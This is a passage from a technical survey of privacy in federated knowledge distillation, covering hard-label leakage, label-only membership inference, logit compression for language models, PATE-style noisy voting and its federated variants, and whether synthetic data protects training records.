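When data is evenly divided among clients, hard labels don't reduce accuracy. But when each client has only one digit, hard labels carry no information about the image, because a client that has seen only 7s labels every digit as a 7. That client's soft labels still show that a 1 looks more like a 7 than an 8 does. Selective-FD recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it creates another leak. If a client returns labels only for images that look like 7s, the server can tell that it holds 7s.

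Hard labels would probably also reveal the mix of classes in a client's training data. Shi and colleagues' attack averages a client's probabilities over a balanced set of inputs, but a server could count the client's hard labels on those inputs instead. A client with a disproportionate number of cat photos will probably label more unclear images as cats.

### Attacks that need only the top class

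Membership attacks can work without confidence scores. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, found that a model's decision boundary tends to be farther from records it trained on than from other records. An attacker can change a record little by little until the model's label switches. If that takes a large change, the record was probably in the training data.

Label-only attacks defeat defences that only disguise the scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) calls such defences "confidence masking" and argues that sending fewer or less precise scores is unlikely to stop these attacks. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that a more elaborate defence, HAMP, also failed against a label-only attack. HAMP replaces the real logits with logits the model produces on random noise, rearranged to match the real ranking,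 so the attacker still sees the model's real top class.

Defences against copying a model have the same limit. The defence in *ADS-C* alters the probabilities but never changes the top class. Students that trained on the altered probabilities lost 17 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 30 on CIFAR-10, and did worse than students that trained on hard labels. A copier who knows this can ignore the probabilities and train on the top class instead.

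Label-only attacks are harder to carry out in federated distillation. *OSLO* (2024) notes that existing attacks typically need many queries and find few members at low false-positive rates. They also require the attacker to choose the inputs, so a server that receives hard labels only on agreed random inputs can't run them on the client. It could run them on a copy of the client's model, but a copy trained on hard labels would probably be less faithful.

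Text written by a language model is also a series of hard labels, one for each word, but it can carry far more information than a class label. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* compared six ways to distil language models and attacked the students to find the teacher's private training records. For the OPT family of models, students trained on text written by the teacher exposed 67% more of these records at a false-positive rate of 1% than students of the other methods. The paper's explanation is that the teacher had memorised private sentences and probably repeated some of them in its answers. The absolute leak was small, as attacks on OPT students found on average about 1.8% of the records at that rate across all methods, compared with 1% for guessing.

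DSL's language models also send text, but only lists of numbers, which can't contain private sentences. These lists may still leak information in other ways, since Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered secret PINs from number lists.

### Rounding a language model's logits

A language model's full logits make very large messages. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, so its predictions for 2,048 texts take up 393 MiB at 32 bits per number. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) presents a way to compress such messages for places with slow connections, such as remote clinics and ships.

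In their system, clients train copies of a shared model on private text and run them on the same unlabelled texts. For each text, a client sends the logits for the next word piece, and the server averages these over clients and trains a student on the result. The compression has four steps:

1. The client finds the midpoint between its largest and smallest logit for the text and subtracts it from all of them.
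2. It adds a small random offset to each logit, between minus half and plus half of one rounding step.
3. It rounds each result to the nearest of $2^b$ evenly spaced values between $-L$ and $L$, and sends its position using $b$ bits.
4. The server generates the same offsets from a shared random sequence and subtracts them.

Step 1 subtracts the midpoint of the largest and smallest logits from every logit. The client never has to send the midpoint, because a softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. Without this step, many logits fall outside the range. For example, if three logits are −50, −46 and −35 and the range is −40 to 40, the first two both become −40 and the gap between them disappears. Subtracting the midpoint, −42.5, gives −7.5, −3.5 and 7.5, which all fit.

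The random offsets keep clients from all making the same rounding error. Suppose four clients all have a logit of 2, and the allowed values are multiples of 5. Without offsets, all four round to 0, and so the average is 0. If the clients add offsets of −2, −0.5, 1 and 2 before rounding, they get 0, 0, 5 and 5. The server subtracts the offsets and gets 2, 0.5, 4 and 3, which average about 2.4.

Dubey and Huo prove a limit on what this costs. If no logit falls outside the range, each client's error is spread evenly over one rounding step $\Delta$, so its variance is $\Delta^2/12$. Averaging over $K$ clients divides the variance by $K$, and the expected KL divergence that the errors cause is at most half of what remains:

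$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{\Delta^2}{24K} = \frac{L^2}{6K(2^b-1)^2}$$

The limit doesn't grow with vocabulary size. With four clients and $L = 40$, it is 0.001 at 8 bits and 0.30 at 4 bits.

In a test of the method, four clients trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for five rounds. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text, was 59.2 before training.

| What clients send | Final perplexity | Total upload |
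|---|---|---|
| Weights, 32 bits | 30.8 | 9.3 GiB |
| LoRA adapters, 8 bits | 32.2 | 5.6 MiB |
| Logits, 32 bits | 43.6 | 7.7 GiB |
| Logits, compressed to 8 bits | 44.2 | 1.9 GiB |
| Logits, compressed to 4 bits | 43.3 | 1.0 GiB |
| Logits, compressed to 2 bits | 65.9 | 0.5 GiB |
| Logits, simply rounded to 8 bits | 59.0 | 1.9 GiB |

Simple rounding worked worst at the start, when more than half of the logits fell outside the range. After the first round, the student's perplexity was 145, compared with 40.5 for full logits. At 8 bits, the full method did slightly worse than full logits in these tests, which used three runs per setting, but a larger comparison with ten runs showed no detectable loss. Centring the logits helped at every precision. The random offsets made no detectable difference at 8 bits, but leaving them out at 2 bits raised the perplexity to over 6,000.

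When all the clients used the same model, sharing adapters gave much better predictions than sharing 8-bit logits, with about 350 times less traffic. Logits are more useful when clients' models differ. In a test that mixed GPT-2 with GPT-Neo, a different architecture whose weights can't be averaged with GPT-2's, the student reached a perplexity of 47.7 with 8-bit logits and 47.2 with full ones.

Saving bits this way doesn't protect privacy, and Dubey and Huo say explicitly that they claim no differential privacy. The method aims to let the server reconstruct the average logits as accurately as possible, which improves the student but also preserves whatever the logits reveal. An 8-bit message is still 98 MiB per client per round, while the full set of training articles is about 11 MB. Hard labels for the same 2,048 texts would take 4 kB.

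The random offsets don't hide anything from the server either, because it knows them and subtracts them. Keeping the offsets secret would add some uncertainty, but not a useful formal guarantee. A logit with a secret offset can round only to one of the two nearest allowed values. If adding one patient's record moves the logit past an allowed value, the client can send a value that would have been impossible without that record, and the server would then know for certain that the patient was in the data.

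## PATE and later methods: adding noise with a privacy guarantee

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) limits how much one patient's record can change a client's answers. Rounding and hard labels only make those answers less detailed. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced PATE for a single organisation that holds all the data. Several federated systems have since borrowed from it, but their guarantees often cover less.

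### A vote with noise

PATE works in four steps:

1. The organisation splits its private records into separate parts and trains one teacher on each part.
2. For each unlabelled public input, every teacher votes for a class.
3. The organisation adds random noise to each class's vote count and releases only the class with the highest noisy count.
4. A student trains on the public inputs and the released labels.

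If $n_j(x)$ teachers vote for class $j$ on input $x$, the released label is

$$f(x) = \arg\max_j \left\{ n_j(x) + \mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) \right\}.$$

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. Its typical size is $1/\gamma$, so a smaller $\gamma$ means more noise and more privacy.

Each record is in only one teacher's training data, so changing a record can change at most one vote per input. If that vote moves from "cat" to "dog", the count for cat falls by one, the count for dog rises by one, and the other counts stay the same. This holds however much the record affects its teacher, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the teachers were built.

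Laplace noise $u$ has a probability density proportional to $e^{-\gamma|u|}$, so shifting a count by one makes any noisy value of that count at most $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely. Two counts shift, so any set of noisy counts becomes at most $e^{\gamma} \cdot e^{\gamma} = e^{2\gamma}$ times as likely. The winning label depends only on the noisy counts, so each released label satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2\gamma$.

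Training the student adds nothing to this cost. Let $A(D)$ be the released labels and $g$ the whole procedure that turns them into a student. The student belongs to some set $S$ exactly when the labels belong to the set $g^{-1}(S)$ of labels that produce such a student, so

$$P(g(A(D)) \in S) = P(A(D) \in g^{-1}(S)) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(g(A(D')) \in S) + \delta.$$

The argument holds for any architecture, temperature or loss, and also if $g$ is an attack. The organisation can publish the student's weights without weakening the guarantee, but it has to keep the teachers secret.

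### Two votes compared

For handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers and $\gamma = 0.05$, which gives noise with a typical size of 20. Suppose 240 teachers vote for 7 and 10 vote for 1 on one image, while 130 vote for 7 and 120 vote for 1 on another. The table gives an upper limit on the chance that the noise makes a class other than 7 win.

| | 240 votes to 10 | 130 votes to 120 |
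|---|---|---|
| Chance that 7 loses | 0.021% | 40% |
| The same, if one teacher switches from 7 to 1 | 0.022% | 43% |

In the near-unanimous vote, an attacker who sees the label learns almost nothing about any one teacher. In the split vote, one teacher changing its vote shifts the odds by a few percentage points. Both votes stay within the limit of $2\gamma = 0.1$, but the first is far below it.

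Papernot and colleagues take advantage of this. They add up a measure of privacy cost over all the labels and convert the total to $\varepsilon$ at the end. At the highest setting they compute, the near-unanimous vote costs about 850 times less than the split one. For 100 labels, simply adding the costs would give $\varepsilon = 10$. A standard theorem, which ignores how the votes went, gives

$$\varepsilon = 4T\gamma^2 + 2\gamma\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)} \approx 5.8$$

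for $T = 100$ labels and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The analysis that uses the actual votes gives 2.04.

However, this $\varepsilon$ now depends on private votes, so publishing it also leaks a little information about them. Papernot and colleagues show how to add noise to $\varepsilon$, but report their results without that noise.

### Accuracy, and a more selective version

Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) made three changes to PATE in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*. The first was to replace Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces far fewer extreme values. If the leading class is ahead by four times the noise scale, the wrong class wins about 2% of the time with Laplace noise and about once in ten million times with Gaussian noise.

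"Scalable Private Learning with PATE" also describes a method that withholds an answer when too few teachers agree. Split votes use up the most privacy budget and are the most likely to give a wrong answer, so the student loses little without them. Withholding an answer still reveals something about the votes, so the method adds noise to the leading count before comparing it with a threshold. With 250 teachers on handwritten digits, the threshold was 200 votes.

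In the third change, the teachers skip inputs on which the student already agrees with them. The table shows how both versions performed, with $\delta$ between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-8}$. The 2018 paper divided Glyph, a set of printed characters in 150 classes, among 5,000 teachers.

| Data and version | Labels released | $\varepsilon$ | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
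| Handwritten digits, 2016 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Handwritten digits, 2018 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers, 2016 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers, 2018 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Glyph, 2018, first two changes | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph, 2018, all three changes | 4,341 | 0.84 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

These were strong results for their time. An earlier method that added noise during training had reached 97% on handwritten digits at $\varepsilon = 8$. PATE's student did so well partly because it also learned from unlabelled images. Individual teachers averaged 84% accuracy and their noisy vote reached 93%, but the student reached 98% after training on 9,000 digits, only 100 of them labelled. Those digits came from the same collection as the private ones. A hospital is unlikely to have public scans that match its private scans so closely.

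### When each client is a teacher

A federation's data are already split among clients, so each client can act as one teacher. This strengthens the guarantee, because replacing a client's entire dataset still changes only one vote per input. The same $2\gamma$ therefore covers the whole client and would hide its mix of labels, which noise that protects only single records doesn't. The noise also doesn't grow with the size of the model, unlike the noise added to weight updates.

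If the server adds the noise, it sees every client's vote first. *DP-Hype* (2025), in which clients vote on training settings such as the learning rate, states that its guarantee holds only if the server sees no individual votes. The clients can instead add the noise themselves under secure aggregation, as they can with weight updates, but the server then sees all the noisy counts, not just the winning label. The basic privacy bound of $2\gamma$ per label still holds, because the derivation above covers the full set of noisy counts. The tighter bound for near-unanimous votes doesn't, because it relies on releasing only the winning label.

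To keep that advantage, the clients need a protocol that computes the winning class and reveals nothing else. In *Voting-based Approaches For Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) use secure multi-party computation for this kind of vote and show that it greatly strengthens the privacy guarantee when the leading class wins by a wide margin.

A small federation has a worse problem, because it has too few votes to outweigh the noise. Suppose ten hospitals all vote for the same one of ten classes, with the same noise as in the example above. The right class then wins only about 16% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. Noise with a typical size of 1 would let the right class win almost every time, but the privacy loss could then reach $\varepsilon = 2$ per label, or 200 for 100 labels. The loss would be far smaller for unanimous votes, but hospitals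 with different patients will often disagree, and split votes cause the largest privacy loss.

### FedKT: voting twice

Li, He and Song (2020), in *Practical One-Shot Federated Learning for Cross-Silo Setting*, deal with the shortage of voters by having each party run its own vote. In their system, FedKT, a party divides its records among $t$ teachers, which vote on labels for public inputs, and trains a student on the winning labels. It repeats this $s$ times with different divisions and sends the $s$ students to the server. The server holds a second vote among all the parties' students, counting a party's votes on an input only if all $s$ of its students agree, and trains the final model on the winning labels.

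FedKT offers two guarantees, depending on who adds noise:

- If the server adds noise to the second vote, the guarantee covers a whole party. Replacing a party's data can change all $s$ of its students, which moves $s$ votes from one class to another, so each label costs $2s\gamma$. This protects parties only from people who see the final model. The server has already received every student without noise.
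- If each party adds noise to its own vote, the students themselves are differentially private and the party doesn't have to trust the server. But this guarantee covers single records, not the party's mix of labels.

Giving each party $s$ votes doesn't make the second vote more private, because with $n$ parties the largest possible margin rises from $n$ to $sn$, but the privacy loss per label also rises by a factor of $s$. The benefit has to come from ignoring parties whose students disagree.

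Adding noise inside each party is difficult when the party has few records. A hospital that split 5,000 records among 250 teachers would have only 20 for each. With fewer teachers, each would be more accurate, but the noise would change the result of more votes. Each record also appears in all $s$ divisions, so it affects one teacher in each, and the privacy loss adds up over all $s$ votes on every public input. FedKT can work for companies that each have a lot of data, but a clinic with a few hundred patients probably couldn't use this second guarantee.

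FedKT's parties also send models instead of outputs. This is safe if the parties add the noise. If the server adds it, the server has full access to the weights of the student models it receives and can run membership inference on them.

### A noisy average without a stated budget

Gong, Sharma and colleagues, in *Preserving Privacy in Federated Learning with Ensemble Cross-Domain Knowledge Distillation*, apply PATE's noise to logits. This is FedKD, which the FedIOD paper used for comparison. Each client trains its model to completion and sends its logits on unlabelled public inputs once. For each class $c$, the student's target is

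$$\hat z^c = \sum_k \omega_k^c\, Q(z_k^c) + \mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $z_k^c$ is client $k$'s logit, $Q$ rounds it to one of 200 evenly spaced levels and $\omega_k^c$ is client $k$'s share of all the records of class $c$.

On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and moderately uneven data, FedKD reached 81.0% accuracy and sent 0.078 GB, while federated averaging reached 78.6% and sent 58 GB. On very uneven data, FedKD was less accurate than federated averaging, at 65.5% against 68.4%. On chest X-rays, with five clients and labelled public data, its average AUC was 85.8, almost the same as from training on all the images together.

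The paper describes this as a stronger privacy guarantee but gives no $\varepsilon$. In PATE, one vote can change a count by at most one. A logit has no such limit unless the client clips it. Suppose logits range from −10 to 10 and the 20 clients have equal shares of every class. Replacing one client's data could change each of its logits by 20, and therefore each weighted sum by 1. With the default noise, which has a typical size of 1, the privacy loss could reach $\varepsilon = 1$ per logit, 10 per image with ten classes, and 500,000 over 50,000 public images.

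The true privacy loss may be much lower, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The largest logit comes from the private models and the class shares come from the private records, so both leak some information themselves. A client that holds nearly all the records of one class has a weight near 1 for that class, and the noise then protects it about 20 times less than in the example. The rounding gives no guarantee either, because it isn't random. The formula adds the noise after the sum, so a server that computes the sum sees each client's rounded logits.

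When the group later compared FedKD with FedIOD on the same task under a formal privacy budget, FedKD lost much of its accuracy. The 81% is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy with real privacy protection.

### FedKT-CSD: noise on statistics of the private images

Clients can also put the noise into the synthetic inputs. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, present FedKT-CSD, which has no connection to FedKT beyond the name and the idea of knowledge transfer. Its clients train nothing. As in FedSD2C, they all use the same public autoencoder, which here turns an image into a code of 128 numbers:

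1. Each client encodes its private images and shortens any code longer than a fixed length $R$.
2. For each class, it adds up the codes and, separately, the products of every pair of numbers within each code. It also counts its images.
3. Secure aggregation gives the server the totals over all clients.
4. The server adds Gaussian noise to the two sums and works out a mean and covariance for each class.
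5. It draws new codes from a bell curve with that mean and covariance, decodes them into images and trains a classifier on them.

Swapping one image for another of the same class changes the sum of codes by at most $2R$ and the sum of products by at most $2R^2$. These bounds determine how much noise the server needs. The length $R$ comes from the autoencoder's design, not from anyone's data. By the same argument as for PATE's student, the server can generate any number of images from the noisy statistics without further privacy loss.

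Hoefler and colleagues tested this with 20 clients at $\varepsilon = 10$. The best competing method was FedSD2C, which sends condensed images without the noise needed for a formal privacy guarantee. Accuracy is in percent.

| Data | FedKT-CSD, very uneven | FedSD2C, very uneven | FedKT-CSD, few classes per client | FedSD2C, few classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite photos) | 81.0 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 54.6 |
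| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 75.0 | 69.5 | 75.2 | 65.5 |
| ImageNette (ten easy photo classes) | 62.2 | 57.2 | 62.5 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 21.0 |

FedKT-CSD is unaffected by how the images are divided between clients, even with 1,000 clients, because the totals are the same. Its weakness is that a single bell curve per class describes photos poorly. Even without noise, it reaches only about 65% accuracy on ImageNette. A diffusion model fine-tuned with DP-SGD on pooled data beat it on three of the four datasets at the same $\varepsilon$. When each of the 20 clients trained its own diffusion model instead, the accuracy of the diffusion approach on EuroSAT fell from 84.6% to 31.6%.

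A client uploads 327.5 KB for ten classes, compared with about 45 MB for the weights of a ResNet-18. The upload grows with the number of classes, so 100 classes would take about 3.3 MB. Clients also need the autoencoder, which is 1.2 GB. A 9 MB autoencoder reduces the upload to 84 KB, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNette to 48.6%.

A privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 10$ gives little formal protection, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ accuracy on ImageNette fell to about 25%. A membership attack at $\varepsilon = 10$ did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.501), though AUROC is an average and can miss a few exposed records.

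A hospital may also want to hide the class of each record, but the guarantee covers only the image, because the server uses the exact number of images in each class. Hoefler and colleagues describe an extension that adds noise to these counts but haven't tested it. More seriously, the server sees the exact totals before it adds the noise. If only one patient in the federation has a certain disease, the total for that class is that patient's code, which the server can decode. The guarantee therefore protects patients from whoever receives the images or the classifier, but only if the server can be trusted. Clients could add the noise themselves before masking, but Hoefler and colleagues leave this for future work.

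### Does synthetic data protect privacy without noise?

Many systems with generated inputs add no noise and rely for privacy on the student never seeing a private record. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, tested this protection on CIFAR-10. To represent the most exposed records, they added up to 500 deliberately mislabelled photos to the private data, since models tend to memorise these. They then ran LiRA on the final model, which had trained only on substitute data. The table shows the share of mislabelled members LiRA found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

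| How the final model trained | Accuracy | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| On all the private photos | 94.8% | 100% |
| On 20,000 selected private photos | 92.6% | 72.9% |
| Distillation on generated images | 92.1% | 43.4% |
| On images from a fine-tuned diffusion model | 82.6% | 12.7% |
| On a condensed dataset, started from outside photos | 80.4% | 0.2% |
| DP-SGD, long training | 90.4% | 9.3% |
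| DP-SGD, short training | 83.3% | 0.4% |

The third row matters most for federated distillation. A generator made images using a teacher's weights, and a student learned to match the teacher's outputs on them. The student never saw a private photo, yet it exposed 43% of the mislabelled ones. Zhao and Zhang compared one generated image with a private photo that looked nothing like it, and the teacher's logits for the two had a correlation of 0.999. The generated images apparently triggered the teacher's memory of the wrong labels, and the student copied part of it. The student gave only 5% of the mislabelled photos their wrong label, so a test based only on its top answer would have missed most of the leak.

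A low attack score can also be misleading. One condensation method that started from private photos exposed only 1.5% of the mislabelled members, but some of its synthetic images were clearly recognisable copies of those photos.

DP-SGD had the best balance of accuracy, leakage and computing time, but its two models had $\varepsilon$ of about 44 million and 180 million, too large for a useful privacy guarantee. Zhao and Zhang show that a little noise during training worked better than synthetic data against this attack, but not that either would stop a stronger one.

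Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, attack condensed datasets directly. The attacker downloads a published dataset and infers which method and network produced it from how a model's loss falls during training. The attacker then trains a similar network on the dataset and uses its internal signals and outputs to judge whether a given photo was in the original data. On CIFAR-10, the attack identified up to 77.6% of member photos at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Datasets that trained better models generally leaked more.

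That figure is hard to reconcile with Zhao and Zhang's. For DATM, one of the condensation methods in both papers, Chen and colleagues identified more than 70% of members with 1,000 images per class, while Zhao and Zhang identified 1.3% at the same size. The attacks and the target photos differ, but the data split may matter more. Chen and colleagues describe the members as a fifth of CIFAR-10 that they kept out of the condensation, and they use a different photo collection as auxiliary data. If that description is accurate, the attack may partly be learning to distinguish the two collections. The experiment needs repeating with members and non-members from the same source before anyone relies on the 77.6%.

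### Which inputs the guarantee covers

PATE's privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the input's content, because changing one client's vote changes at most two counts, each by at most one, whether the input is a scan, a generated face or random pixels. A federation could replace public inputs with random ones and keep the same $\varepsilon$ for the same number of labels, and the guarantee would hold for any student trained on those labels.

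This works only if the choice of inputs reveals nothing private, because the noise protects only the answers. If a clinic draws random inputs from the range of its own records, those inputs can reveal its oldest patient's age, however much noise it adds to its answers. A generator trained against private classifiers can leak private information too, so FedIOD also needs noise in its generator's training. The federation can use earlier noisy answers to choose inputs, provided it counts the privacy budget those answers used. The images from FedKT-CSD could also serve as proxy inputs, with the privacy budgets for the images and the answers added together.

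Random inputs may still be a poor match for PATE, because the student learns less from each label and each label weakens the privacy guarantee. Distributed Subliminal Learning used 4,096 inputs per client in each round on CIFAR-10. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula above gives $\varepsilon \approx 72$ for a single round of noisy votes on that many shared inputs. That much noise also requires hundreds of clients, and those experiments had 20.

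Near-unanimous votes would reduce the privacy loss, but on random inputs they may not teach the student much. On uniform noise, the convolutional networks in those experiments kept giving the same few answers, so their votes would probably cause little privacy loss but teach the student almost nothing. On blurred inputs their answers varied more, which helped the student, but any disagreement between clients would increase the privacy loss. Nobody seems to have tried noisy voting on random inputs, so it is unknown whether some kind of input would give informative votes with little privacy loss.
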